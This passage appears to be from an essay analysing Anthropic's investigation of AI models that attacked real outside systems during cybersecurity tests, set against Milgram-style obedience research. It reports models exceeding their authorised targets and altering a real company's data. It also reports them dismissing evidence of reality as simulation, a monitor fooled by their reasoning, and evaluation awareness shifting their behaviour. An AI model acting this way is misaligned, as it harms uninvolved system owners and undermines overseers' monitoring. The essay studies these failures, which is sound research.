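| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | Part of a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
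| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered the data of a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise |

In its July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up and said that the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that everything they met was simulated. By September, Anthropic had decided that what the models wrote didn't justify such strong claims about what they believed.

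The change of mind came mostly from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers can restart a model at any moment in a recorded run, alter what it has just seen, and watch what it does next. They can also stop it and ask it a question without changing the original run, whereas Milgram could only question his participants afterwards.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of that evidence by itself, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. When real security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

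Its answers about harm also changed. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might affect real systems. By about the 250th of its nearly 1,900 actions, only around 15% did, although the evidence was no weaker. Its answers were also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when the question came with a promise that the answer would stay private (27% against 13%). Anthropic cautions that small changes in a question's wording affected the answers. Still, the timing suggests that the model more likely adjusted its belief to fit the decision than based the decision on that belief.

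In another experiment that supports this, the researchers added signs that the connection was real just before Mythos 5 committed itself. The share of replies mentioning that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of cases with or without the signs. In those cases it took the kind of chance that one of Milgram's doubting participants had refused to take. Only a flat statement that the address was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

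Momentum also mattered. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspected a similar effect in their shock experiment.

The researchers also used a tool that translates the model's activations into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, the tool's output described it as real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

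The internal research model looked better in the July account because it stopped when it recognised a real company, but this seems to have been luck. When the researchers replayed the run from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It had earlier spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and still reached the wrong answer. The model did stop reliably when it was given a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that command, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

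The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so was broken. Milgram's participants, by contrast, could end the session by refusing a fifth time.

Opus 4.7 was different because it correctly identified the company it was attacking as real. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time, and it tended to assume that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a record that proved the company's age made no difference. When the researchers added a notice on the company's system forbidding access, the share of runs in which the model accessed the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was reading. A direct message from the operator forbidding access reduced that share to zero.

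Anthropic concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and recklessly pursued the task even where this could do harm. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or had tried to hide what they did. The pretext of a simulation also persuaded one of Anthropic's AI monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

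Anthropic didn't find a single cause in training. One possible cause is that models practise on so many mock websites that they tend to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. Another is that Anthropic left out some tasks from Mythos 5's training that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. A version trained on more such tasks showed less biased reasoning, which gives the second explanation some experimental support.

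All of this evidence comes from a handful of runs in one outside partner's tests. Anthropic investigated its own models, largely using other models as graders, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Such incidents therefore look rare, but the four known ones happened under unusual conditions, in tests where a model was told to attack something and had no solution it could reach.

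Anthropic also tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what a model does when it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

### Harmless, fictional or watched

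These models can all be described as not taking the situation seriously, but they do this in three different ways, which have different effects.

A model may believe that nobody can get hurt, as Orne and Holland thought Milgram's participants did, reassured by a calm experimenter. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation best. Like the people who threw acid in Orne and Evans's experiment, it knew that part of the situation was real and assumed that somebody responsible had arranged the rest. It mostly stopped when a notice contradicted that assumption. Mythos 5 fits less well. It also had an assurance, but its actions hardly changed when it began to doubt that assurance, so the belief may have served more as an excuse. The participants who trusted Milgram were also correct, whereas the models' trust led them to access other people's computers.

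A model may instead treat a request as fiction when the answer would work just as well outside the story. It needn't believe anything false to do this, because it can know that the chemist in the story is imaginary while writing instructions that a reader could follow. Orne and Holland's argument doesn't cover this case, because a participant who correctly thought the shock machine was a prop couldn't injure anyone with it. It isn't clear how often models reason this way, since the traces that Qin and colleagues studied contain far more appeals to loyalty to the character than to the story being unreal. Researchers could ask a model whether a reader could use its answer, and then see whether saying yes made it more likely to refuse.

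Finally, a model may suspect a test and behave *better*, as Fable 5.2 seems to have done. This has no counterpart in the obedience studies that Orne and Holland discussed, where suspicion gave people a reason to continue. A participant who guessed that Milgram was studying his conscience would have had a motive to stop, but Holland's forewarned volunteers didn't obey significantly less. The nearest human example may be the guards in the BBC prison study, who knew they might appear on television.

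In both the first and third cases, a model notices that something is artificial, but the effects are opposite. The belief that nothing was real seems to have made harmful actions easier, while the belief that someone was measuring the model's behavior made cheating rarer. A test that records only whether a model has noticed it is in a test would not distinguish these beliefs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If so, the company's results could overstate or understate how well its models behave, depending on which belief the models held. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling some models that the environment is simulated, others that somebody is grading their conduct, others both, and the rest neither.
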